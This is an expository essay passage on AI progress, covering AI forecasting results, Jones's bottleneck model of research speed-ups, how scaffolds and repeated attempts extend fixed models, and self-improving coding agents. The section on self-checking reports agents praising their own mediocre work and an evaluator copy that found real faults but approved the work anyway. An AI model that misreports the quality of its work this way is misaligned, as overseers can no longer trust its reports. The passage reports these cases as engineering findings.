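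AI forecasters have improved quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions. The models appeared to beat the average of the human crowd but were well behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a leading model from October 2024 scored 0.117 on the ForecastBench benchmark, where lower is better, and one from a year later scored 0.102. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, about another year of progress at that rate.

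By July 2026 that gap had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically reliable difference between the superforecasters and the best systems. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes that AI systems have even matched the superforecasters. The company objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares new AI systems with people who made their forecasts in 2024. It also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one was still ahead in April. Its commercial interest doesn't make these objections wrong, and only a new contest, with people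 and AI systems forecasting the same questions, can answer the first.

On another platform, Metaculus, professional forecasters kept a clearer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 standard models were approaching the site's community forecast but were still far behind its professionals. That comparison left out systems with scaffolds built for forecasting. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports the best results on ForecastBench with such a system, which keeps a running summary of the evidence and its current probability estimate. At least some of the recent progress may therefore come from how models are used.

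*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) offers the strongest support for irreducible error. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see a prediction market's price, which is itself a forecast. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that no human or AI forecaster had reliably beaten the price. We would expect this result if only chance remained, but also if traders had already used the available information. Future systems might find more information.

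Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but we would also see parity if AI systems were about to overtake people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench by 2028. A large and lasting AI lead on geopolitical questions would show that trained people had not been close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

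### Smith's middle position

Smith thinks individual intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level. He points out that AI has become very capable while daily life has changed little. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, since factories also changed slowly after the first electric motors. Smith argues that even if the ceiling exists, AI could transform production in three ways.

The most straightforward advantage of AI over human minds is that it can be copied. A company can build more data centres and run more AI systems, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. He expects something like another industrial revolution, in which each person directs many machines, though he doesn't expect output to grow without limit.

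AI could also spread practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Smith's example is Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that manufacture computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small techniques spread among employees. If a factory recorded its work with cameras and sensors, AI might find such techniques and suggest improvements. Managers at the steel mill Hendel and Spiegel studied credited similar small experiments for its rising output, but AI could compare far more data than a crew can.

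Most speculatively, he suggests that AI could discover "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to understand. He points to language, which AI models handle well although linguists never found simple laws that describe it. Language is an unusually favourable case, because people have produced vast amounts of text to learn from. Scientists have much less data on many of the materials and physical processes he hopes AI will explain.

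Smith's position falls partly on each side of the dispute. Running more copies of the same model is application, since its weights stay fixed. Recording factory work and testing improvements is mostly application too, although the model must be capable enough to interpret the recordings. Discovering cloud laws, however, would probably require training new models on scientific data. Those models would have greater underlying capability, even if nobody would call them more intelligent than a person.

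Some of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky counts larger and faster minds among the improvements that could feed an explosion, while Chollet treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence. Smith's forecast is closer to Hanson's, because he expects gains to spread through investment across the economy. He gives good reasons to think these gains could be very large without smarter models, but he doesn't estimate how quickly they would arrive. Their pace depends partly on work that extra copies of a model can't speed up. Thousands of AI systems could suggest changes to a refinery within minutes, but its operators could test only a few changes at a time.

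## How much progress extra intelligence buys when other steps are slow

If a refinery can't test changes any faster, one more suggestion adds little, so economists would say that the *marginal return* to new suggestions is low. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help much. Amodei wanted to know what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful.

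He lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and people respond to experiments at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could predict only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and ethical limits rule out some shortcuts, and the laws of physics rule out others. All five limits would apply even if it never became harder to make a mind more intelligent.

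Amodei expects these limits to prevent an overnight transformation, but he rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He guesses that AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models what such a speedup would require.

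### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and analysing the results. People can do all of them and machines can do some. His "machines" include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory has a fixed budget, which it divides between machines and researchers so as to make progress as fast as possible. The model uses four main quantities:

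- $\gamma$ is the share of research tasks that machines do.
- $M$ is how productive machines are at those tasks, on average.
- $\theta$ describes how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest.
- $s$ is the share of research spending that goes to machines, or more exactly to everything except labour.

The value of $\theta$ determines which kind of average turns the output of the separate tasks into overall progress. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them improves:

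| Kind of average | $\theta$ | Result if one task rises to 100 | Result if one task rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 50.5 | unlimited |
| Geometric | 0 | 10 | unlimited |
| Harmonic | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Smallest value | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic average works like the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers half the route at 50 kilometres an hour and the other half instantly averages 100, and can raise that average only by driving the slow half faster. Jones assumes that $\theta$ is negative and mostly sets it at −1.

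Now suppose that machines become $\lambda$ times as productive at the tasks they already do. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

$$\left[\,1 - s\,(1-\lambda^{-b})\,\right]^{-1/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\theta}{\theta - 1}$$

The exponent $b$ reflects both how strong the bottlenecks are and how freely the laboratory can move money between tasks. It lies between 0 and 1 when $\theta$ is negative, and slow tasks matter more when $b$ is higher. If $\theta = -1$, then $b = \tfrac{-1}{-2} = \tfrac12$, so $\lambda^{-b}$ is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ and the outer exponent is −2.

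### Infinitely good machines and Amdahl's law

Labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones usually sets $s$ at 1/3. A 1 percent improvement in machines then makes progress about a third of a percent faster. If machines become infinitely good at their present tasks, $\lambda^{-b}$ falls to zero and the speed-up is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac13\right)^{-2} = \left(\tfrac32\right)^2 = 2.25$$

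Computer scientists know almost the same calculation as *Amdahl's law*. If a share $p$ of a program's running time becomes $\lambda$ times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/\lambda}$$

For example, a program that spends 30 minutes calculating and 60 minutes reading files takes 90 minutes. With an infinitely fast processor it would still take 60, so a faster processor can never make it more than 1.5 times as fast. Jones's formula becomes Amdahl's law if we set $b$ to 1 and replace the share of spending with the share of running time.

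The laboratory's ceiling of 2.25 is Amdahl's 1.5 multiplied by itself. When the machine tasks become free and instant, progress speeds up 1.5 times, as in the program. The laboratory can also shift the third of its budget that it spent on machines to researchers, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work.

The second factor of 1.5 may be too high. Jones assumes that wages stay the same, but if many laboratories tried to hire the same specialists at once, wages would rise and the money would buy less. Some slow steps also don't speed up when a laboratory spends more on them. For example, adding doctors doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

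Even the first factor assumes that AI improves everything that isn't labour. Much of that spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which a more intelligent program doesn't directly improve. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the relevant share of spending falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and infinitely good AI speeds up progress by

$$\left(1 - \tfrac16\right)^{-2} = 1.44$$

This would still matter a great deal over time. Jones points out that US productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year has transformed living standards since 1870. Multiplying that rate by 1.44 gives about 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, people become about 15 times as rich at 1.8 percent growth and about 47 times as rich at 2.6 percent.

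### Better machines compared with wider use

A laboratory can also speed up by giving more tasks to the machines it already has. If people keep only a fraction $\rho$ of the tasks they do now, and machines get no better, Jones's speed-up is

$$\left[\,\rho + (1-\rho)\,\frac{s}{\gamma}\,\right]^{-1/b}$$

Suppose that machines do half of all research tasks, so $\gamma = 1/2$, with $s = 1/3$ and $\theta = -1$ as before. Machines that become 100 times as productive at their present tasks give

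$$\left[\,1 - \tfrac13\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\right)\right]^{-2} = 0.7^{-2} \approx 2.04$$

Unimproved machines that take over 90 percent of the remaining human tasks give

$$\left[\,0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1/3}{1/2}\,\right]^{-2} = 0.7^{-2} \approx 2.04$$

In this example, using the same machines more widely speeds up research as much as improving them a hundredfold. The exact match depends on the starting values. Machines that do half of the tasks for a third of the money must already be four times as cost-effective as people. If they were only as cost-effective as people, they would take half of the money, and giving them the remaining tasks would not speed up research. Wider use therefore helps only if the machines are already more cost-effective than people, and the example assumes that they would be just as good at the new tasks.

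The two kinds of progress are far more powerful together. Jones gives ceilings of 2.25, 4 and 225 for infinitely good machines that take over none, 25 percent and 90 percent of the human tasks. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas:

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
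| 25% | 1.19 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 225 | unlimited |

The ceilings in the last column equal $(\tfrac23\rho)^{-2}$. With 25 percent of human tasks automated, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the ceiling is $(\tfrac12)^{-2} = 4$. With 90 percent automated, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the ceiling is $(\tfrac{1}{15})^{-2} = 225$.

In the model, the two changes together make research 59 times as fast, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 2.04 would give only about four times. While people do half of all the tasks, much faster machines add little because they spend most of their time waiting for people. Their speed matters much more once people do only 5 percent of the tasks.

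Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. However productive machines become, they can't do this without taking over slightly more than half of the research tasks humans now do. They must be about 100 times as productive if they take over 60 percent of the tasks, but only about 10 times if they take over 80 percent. So if a model does 60 percent of the tasks and is 10 times as productive, making it another ten times as productive would speed up progress about as much as extending it to another 20 percent of the tasks.

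### Does wider use need better models?

In Jones's model, better machines raise $M$ and wider use raises $\gamma$. Wider use can come from applying existing AI models better or from building more capable ones. People may still do a task because nobody has connected an existing AI model to the data and instruments the task needs, in which case a good scaffold could be enough. They may also do it because no existing AI model can, and then wider use has to wait for a better one.

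Reliability is often the obstacle. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones said that 98 percent is an excellent exam score, but the wrong 2 percent can ruin a research project. A model with an independent 98 percent chance of getting each step right would get through a 50-step project without an error only about 36 percent of the time. Somebody has to check the work, and if a person does it, people are still doing part of the task. Better tests and automatic checks could reduce this work, and so could a more accurate model.

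Capability also affects use through costs. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. A new AI model that is better at everything meets this condition on more tasks, so $\gamma$ rises along with $M$.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds such a link into a model of AI research. When AI technology advances by 1 percent, each unit of computing power can do $\eta$ percent more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$ percent. If $\mu$ is large, much of the wider use of AI is a consequence of more capable AI. The 2.04-fold gain from wider use in the example above therefore counts as progress by application only to the extent that an existing model could do the extra tasks.

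### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The estimate that $\theta$ is about −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of how individuals and teams perform in science and invention. They fitted a formula like the one in Jones's model to each of hundreds of fields and found that $\theta$ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

An important weakness of the study as evidence about AI, which Jones acknowledges in a footnote, is that it compared research with different people, not different machines. He argues that the same principles apply, but their strength may differ. Colleagues on a project may depend heavily on one another because one person's mistake can spoil everyone's work, but that doesn't tell us how far better data analysis could make up for slow experiments.

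The exact value of $\theta$ matters enormously. The table gives the ceilings for infinitely good machines, again with $s = 1/3$:

| $\theta$ | $b$ | No more human tasks automated | 25% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1/3 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| −∞ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 15 |

The ceiling disappears if $\theta$ is zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes this, with research effort proportional to $C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$, where $C$ is cognitive labour and $P$ is physical labour and equipment. A hundredfold increase in $C$ then multiplies research effort by about 25, and further increases keep raising it. If the two inputs instead combined as a harmonic average with the same weights, the same increase would multiply effort by only about 3.3, and further increases would add almost nothing. The paper bases the 0.7 on labour's current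 share of research spending, which does not measure how well more thinking could replace equipment.

Jones also cites the history of computing, saying in his talk that the number of calculations a dollar buys had grown by a factor of about $10^{17}$ in five decades, while total factor productivity in the economy had only about tripled. This is strong evidence that calculation can't easily replace everything else people need, but it doesn't distinguish a $\theta$ of −1 from a $\theta$ of 0. If computing had made up 3 percent of costs throughout, the improvement would have multiplied productivity by only $(10^{17})^{0.03}$, or about 3.2, even with a $\theta$ of 0.

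Jones's example from economics is closer to the question. The calculations for a single large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and a computer does them in about a minute. Yet economists don't seem to be learning about the economy ten times as fast as they did before statistical software. Jones concedes that this progress is hard to measure. Still, if good data and good ideas were not bottlenecks, one would expect it to have at least sped up noticeably.

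Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, noted that computers have transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the work, partly because new tools create new tasks for people. When that happens, $\gamma$ may barely rise even as machines take over more tasks.

Bottlenecks also differ between fields. Jones expects very large gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments dominate, as in drug development. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds that returns depend on both the field and the stage of research. Biology has a lot of data for AI to learn from, whereas physics has few unexplained observations. AI also helps more with design than with finding good questions.

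A faster field doesn't speed up the whole economy in proportion either. As some products become cheap, people spend more of their money on things that are still hard to improve, such as restaurant meals or construction. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Jones describes the result as a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

### Getting around a slow step

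Amodei accepts that severe bottlenecks would limit intelligence at first, but he expects it to provide ways around many of them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator sooner, or improve how clinical trials work. Jones's formulas keep the tasks and their importance fixed, so they include such changes only if someone adjusts the numbers by hand.

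Clinical trials are Amodei's best example. He argues that they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial and gets approval more easily. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Better thinking at the design stage could therefore shorten a drug's trial, even if the trial itself involves no AI. Some trials would still be slow, because rare side effects take many patients to find and effects on ageing take years to appear.

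Amodei bases his tenfold estimate for biology on the view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If many such discoveries remain to be made, and most don't depend on one another, many very able researchers could make them in parallel.

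The long delay before gene editing is good evidence that experiments were not the only bottleneck. The evidence about repeat discoverers is weaker, because successful scientists also get better laboratories, more money and better colleagues. Amodei calls his figure a guess and presents no data on how much faster discoveries would come with more able researchers.

Amodei's forecast and Jones's model conflict less than they seem. Amodei assumes AI that does almost everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. In Jones's model, that means both $\gamma$ and $M$ are very high, which makes tenfold progress possible. The disagreement is about how many tasks AI would really take over, since a technician still has to grow the cells even if an AI system chooses which ones.

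In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy suggests another way around a bottleneck. Machines may not be able to run experiments, but that might matter little if researchers could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, which machines can do. AlphaFold does something like this for one step, since its predictions can save laboratories from having to work out a protein's shape themselves. Jones replies that designing a drug involves many further steps, most of them experimental. Clancy also thinks the steps only people can do will remain important bottlenecks in much of research.

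Research that takes place entirely on computers avoids many of these limits. According to the San Francisco Fed transcript of his talk, Jones named programming and the development of machine-learning algorithms as areas where AI may have its largest effects. But large AI experiments need a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore ask how well cognitive labour can replace computing power in AI research. If it can do so easily, a surge in AI researchers could greatly speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing time.

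### A faster start and the long run

Jones's speed-ups describe the moment when machines improve or take over new tasks. What happens later depends on whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. He represents this with another parameter, $\varphi$, in the relation

$$\dot Z = E\,Z^{\varphi}$$

Here $Z$ is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as productivity, and $\dot Z$ is its rate of increase. $E$ stands for research effort and everything that makes it effective. Dividing $\dot Z$ by $Z$ gives a growth rate of $E\,Z^{\varphi-1}$. If $\varphi$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $Z$ rises unless $E$ keeps increasing. Jones cites evidence that $\varphi$ is below 1 both for the whole economy and for Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips.

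If $\varphi = 0$ and research effort grows by 2 percent a year, productivity also grows by 2 percent a year. Infinitely good machines then give research a permanent, one-time boost, making it 2.25 times as effective. Productivity growth jumps to 4.5 percent but gradually returns to 2 percent. Productivity ends up 2.25 times as high as it would otherwise have been, a gain equivalent to about 41 years of ordinary progress.

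Clancy illustrates the effect of continuing automation with a simplified version of a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In his example, each step in technology takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of human inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, it doubles in a century, so society advances one step per century. If machines also take over 2.3 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the people they free move to the tasks that are left. The labour available for each of those tasks then grows by about 3 percent a year and doubles in about 23 years, so society advances one step in that time.

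As long as every task is essential, long-run growth depends on how fast automation spreads, not on whether machines already do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent. Complete automation is the exception. Clancy supposes that each step lets society build ten times as many robot inventors but only doubles the work required for the next step. Each step then takes a fifth as long as the one before, and growth accelerates until something else limits it.

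A fixed AI model can take over only the tasks it is able to do, so its spread through research would eventually stop. On Clancy's assumptions, growth would then fall back towards the pace set by the number of human researchers, even if the model had taken over almost all research tasks. How soon this happens depends on how much more engineers and users can get the same model to do.

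## How a fixed AI model is made to do more

On its own, a trained language model only turns one piece of text into another. It can't open a file or run a program, so developers add a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. They call the combination an *agent*.

### One software task, step by step

Suppose a shop's billing program prints the wrong date on some invoices, and the owner asks an agent to fix it.

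1. The scaffold assembles a text that contains the request, some general instructions and a description of each tool the model may use.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a command that searches the program's files for the word "date".
3. The scaffold runs the command in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment where mistakes do little damage.
4. The scaffold adds the command and its result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
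5. The loop repeats. The model might open a file, change two lines and run the program's tests. It stops when the model replies that the work is finished, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial version of this loop. The scaffold calls each tool with a name and an input, and gets text back. If the sandbox crashes, the scaffold reports the crash to the model as an error, and the model can retry in a new sandbox.

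The loop helps partly because the model sees the results of its actions. Even rare errors add up over a long task. An agent can go back and correct a mistake, but only if something reveals it, such as a failed test.

### What each part adds and how it fails

**Tools** let a model do things it would otherwise do badly or not at all, such as exact arithmetic or looking up today's news. More tools don't always help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool built for one setup may confuse an agent that works in another.

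**Context management** is necessary because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and the record of a long task outgrows it. The scaffold can replace earlier parts of the record with a summary, which engineers call compaction, or delete old tool results. Either method may lose details the agent needs later, such as that one customer's invoices use a different date format. Anthropic therefore keeps the full record outside the context window, where the agent can look up lost details.

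Models can also become less coherent as the window fills. An engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early when, by its own estimate, it was approaching its limit. Compaction didn't solve this, but starting a fresh session with a written handover did. This approach took extra time and computation, and it works only if the handover includes everything the next session needs.

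**Memory** usually consists of files that the agent writes in one session and reads in another. It partly makes up for the model's inability to learn by updating its weights. Memory is difficult, according to Anthropic, because the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A wrong note can also mislead the agent in every session that uses it.

**Skill documents** are written instructions for a type of work. The Anthropic engineer gave an agent one on visual design, which it used to plan the look of a whole application. But written guidance can have side effects. When the engineer wrote in the grading criteria that the best designs were "museum quality", the designs began to look alike.

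**Self-checking** can be unreliable because agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. The engineer got better results by having a separate copy of the model check the work. At first this evaluator found real faults but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to read its records and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable, and it still missed some faults.

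**Additional copies of the model** can share the work. In one trial, the engineer asked for a program that lets people make simple video games. A planner turned the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, a generator wrote the code in stages, and the evaluator tested each stage as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for completing it, including 27 for one stage.

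A single agent with the same model and request produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although one wall was too high to jump over. It cost more than 20 times as much. This is one example, judged by the person who designed the scaffold, and only controlled comparisons can show how large the gain usually is.

### Repeated attempts

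A simpler way to get more from a fixed model is to let it try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent, of the time. But an average success rate of 20 percent can also mean that the model can't solve half of the tasks and solves the others 40 percent of the time. Ten attempts then solve $0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^{10})$, or about 50 percent, of the tasks, and further attempts add almost nothing.

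Real tasks seem to lie between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source software. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Five attempts solved about 30 percent, but would have solved 58 percent if every problem had been equally hard.

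For many models and tasks, the share $c$ of problems solved within $k$ attempts roughly follows

$$c = e^{\,a k^{b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve through the results for one and 250 attempts has $a \approx -1.84$ and $b \approx -0.21$. It predicts 27 percent for five attempts, close to the actual result. It also implies that the model would need about 24,000 attempts to solve 80 percent. That is far beyond anything the team tried on these problems, so the figure shows only how steeply the cost can rise.

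More attempts can find a correct answer that a model rarely produces, but they don't help if the model lacks the ability to solve the problem. Models in the Pythia family solved none of a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each one. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

The team also compared costs at the prices of 2024. The cost in the last row follows from the price per attempt:

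| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56% | about $540 |

Five attempts with the weaker model cost less and solved more problems than one attempt with a stronger model. But it cost 50 times as much to solve almost twice as many problems as those five attempts had.

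### Why the checker matters

In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes there is a way to recognise the right answer. SWE-bench Lite comes with tests for each problem, but an engineer fixing a new bug often has to write the tests first.

Without a reliable checker, most of the benefit of repeated attempts can disappear. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when the team used a vote or a second model's ratings to choose one answer per problem, the best success rate rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. A vote misses rare correct answers because it selects the most common answer, which stays the same as attempts are added.

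Even a small error rate in the checker matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are then correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise that share, though it does make the checker more likely to accept something.

Software tests make errors of this kind. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. Brown and colleagues ran the tests in the programming-contest set on solutions that the set listed as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of these solutions failed.

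### Measuring application in units of training

It is hard to compare a gain from repeated attempts on mathematics with a gain from web access on factual questions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to raise performance as much as the improvement did. To calculate it:

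1. Measure how well a model that took training computation $C$ performs without the improvement.
2. Measure how well it performs with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training computation $C'$ that a model would need to perform that well without the improvement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Researchers gave a small model further training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The resulting system, Toolformer, did better than GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The improvement on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

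Davidson's team reviewed five types of improvement, each of which has one example here:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | examples that show step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
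| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many possible sequences of actions | over 10 on programming | none | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | a trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data for further training | a small model learns from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the improvements in the review raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These figures don't include the engineers' labour, and some of the improvements made every answer far more expensive. The tool and data examples in the table changed the model's weights, so they count as application only in the looser sense that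 the base model is fixed.

### How far to trust the 2023 figures

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results, without running their own experiments. They looked for a smaller model that, with the improvement, beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training computation was then a minimum value for the gain. Where they found no such pair, they assumed that multiplying training computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one case, 200 times as much computation had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training the checker had raised it by 8 points. They therefore estimated that the better training was equivalent to about 8 times as much computation ($200^{8/20}$).

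This method can give absurd results. It estimated a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test for one combination of better data and voting, and the team considered some of the method's estimates implausibly high. A gain can look enormous because extra training barely helps on the test used. Researchers may also choose tests on which their method does well.

Another reason the estimate for step-by-step reasoning was probably too high is that the largest model in the comparison had received too little training for its size, so a smaller model could easily match it. When the team repeated the estimate with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

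The figures are an even weaker guide to current models. The review covered models up to 2023, and developers now train many models before release to reason step by step and use tools. Asking such a model to reason step by step probably adds much less, because its score without the prompt already includes most of the benefit. But larger models often gained more from these techniques than small ones did, so some gains may have grown.

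The unit also works badly for scaffolds, which matter most for agents. If a bare model can't do a task because it can't run a program, no amount of extra training computation would let it match the agent, so the gain has no meaningful value. We can't simply multiply several gains together either. Davidson and colleagues suspected that improvements overlap when people apply them to the same task, but had too little data to measure the overlap.

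### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

People designed nearly all of the improvements in that review. But a coding agent's scaffold is itself a program, so the agent can try to improve it, as Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine does. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

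The system starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an existing agent, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent examines records of its attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy and keeps any that can still edit programs. It keeps weaker versions too, because a change that hurts at first can lead to a better design later.

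After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents had learned to replace specific lines instead of whole files, make several attempts at a problem, and use another model call to choose the best one. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each problem.

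The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room to improve. The final agent roughly matched the best openly available, independently verified scaffold that people had designed for SWE-bench, but the best private systems still performed better.

Because the system chose agents by their test scores, some of the gain could come from luck or from specialising in those tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each agent on a benchmark it had not been developed on. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. The SWE-bench scaffold also improved results with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent.

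The experiment is a small version of the loop in Yudkowsky's argument, since a better coding agent should also be better at improving its own code. When the team had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improvements helped produce further ones. But the agents could not change the underlying model or the rules for choosing which agent to modify. One run took about two weeks, so the rounds were not especially fast.

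*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later variations on this idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

### Searching for a better program

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves a program for solving a particular problem, not the agent's own scaffold. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system maintains a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. As in Henrich's model of cultural learning, the population can improve even if most altered copies are worse than the original.

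According to Wikipedia, AlphaEvolve was tested on 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution in 75 percent of cases and improving on it in 20 percent. One improvement was on the kissing number problem, which asks how many non-overlapping spheres can touch another sphere of the same size. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms the system optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Anyone can reuse such a program without repeating the search that produced it.

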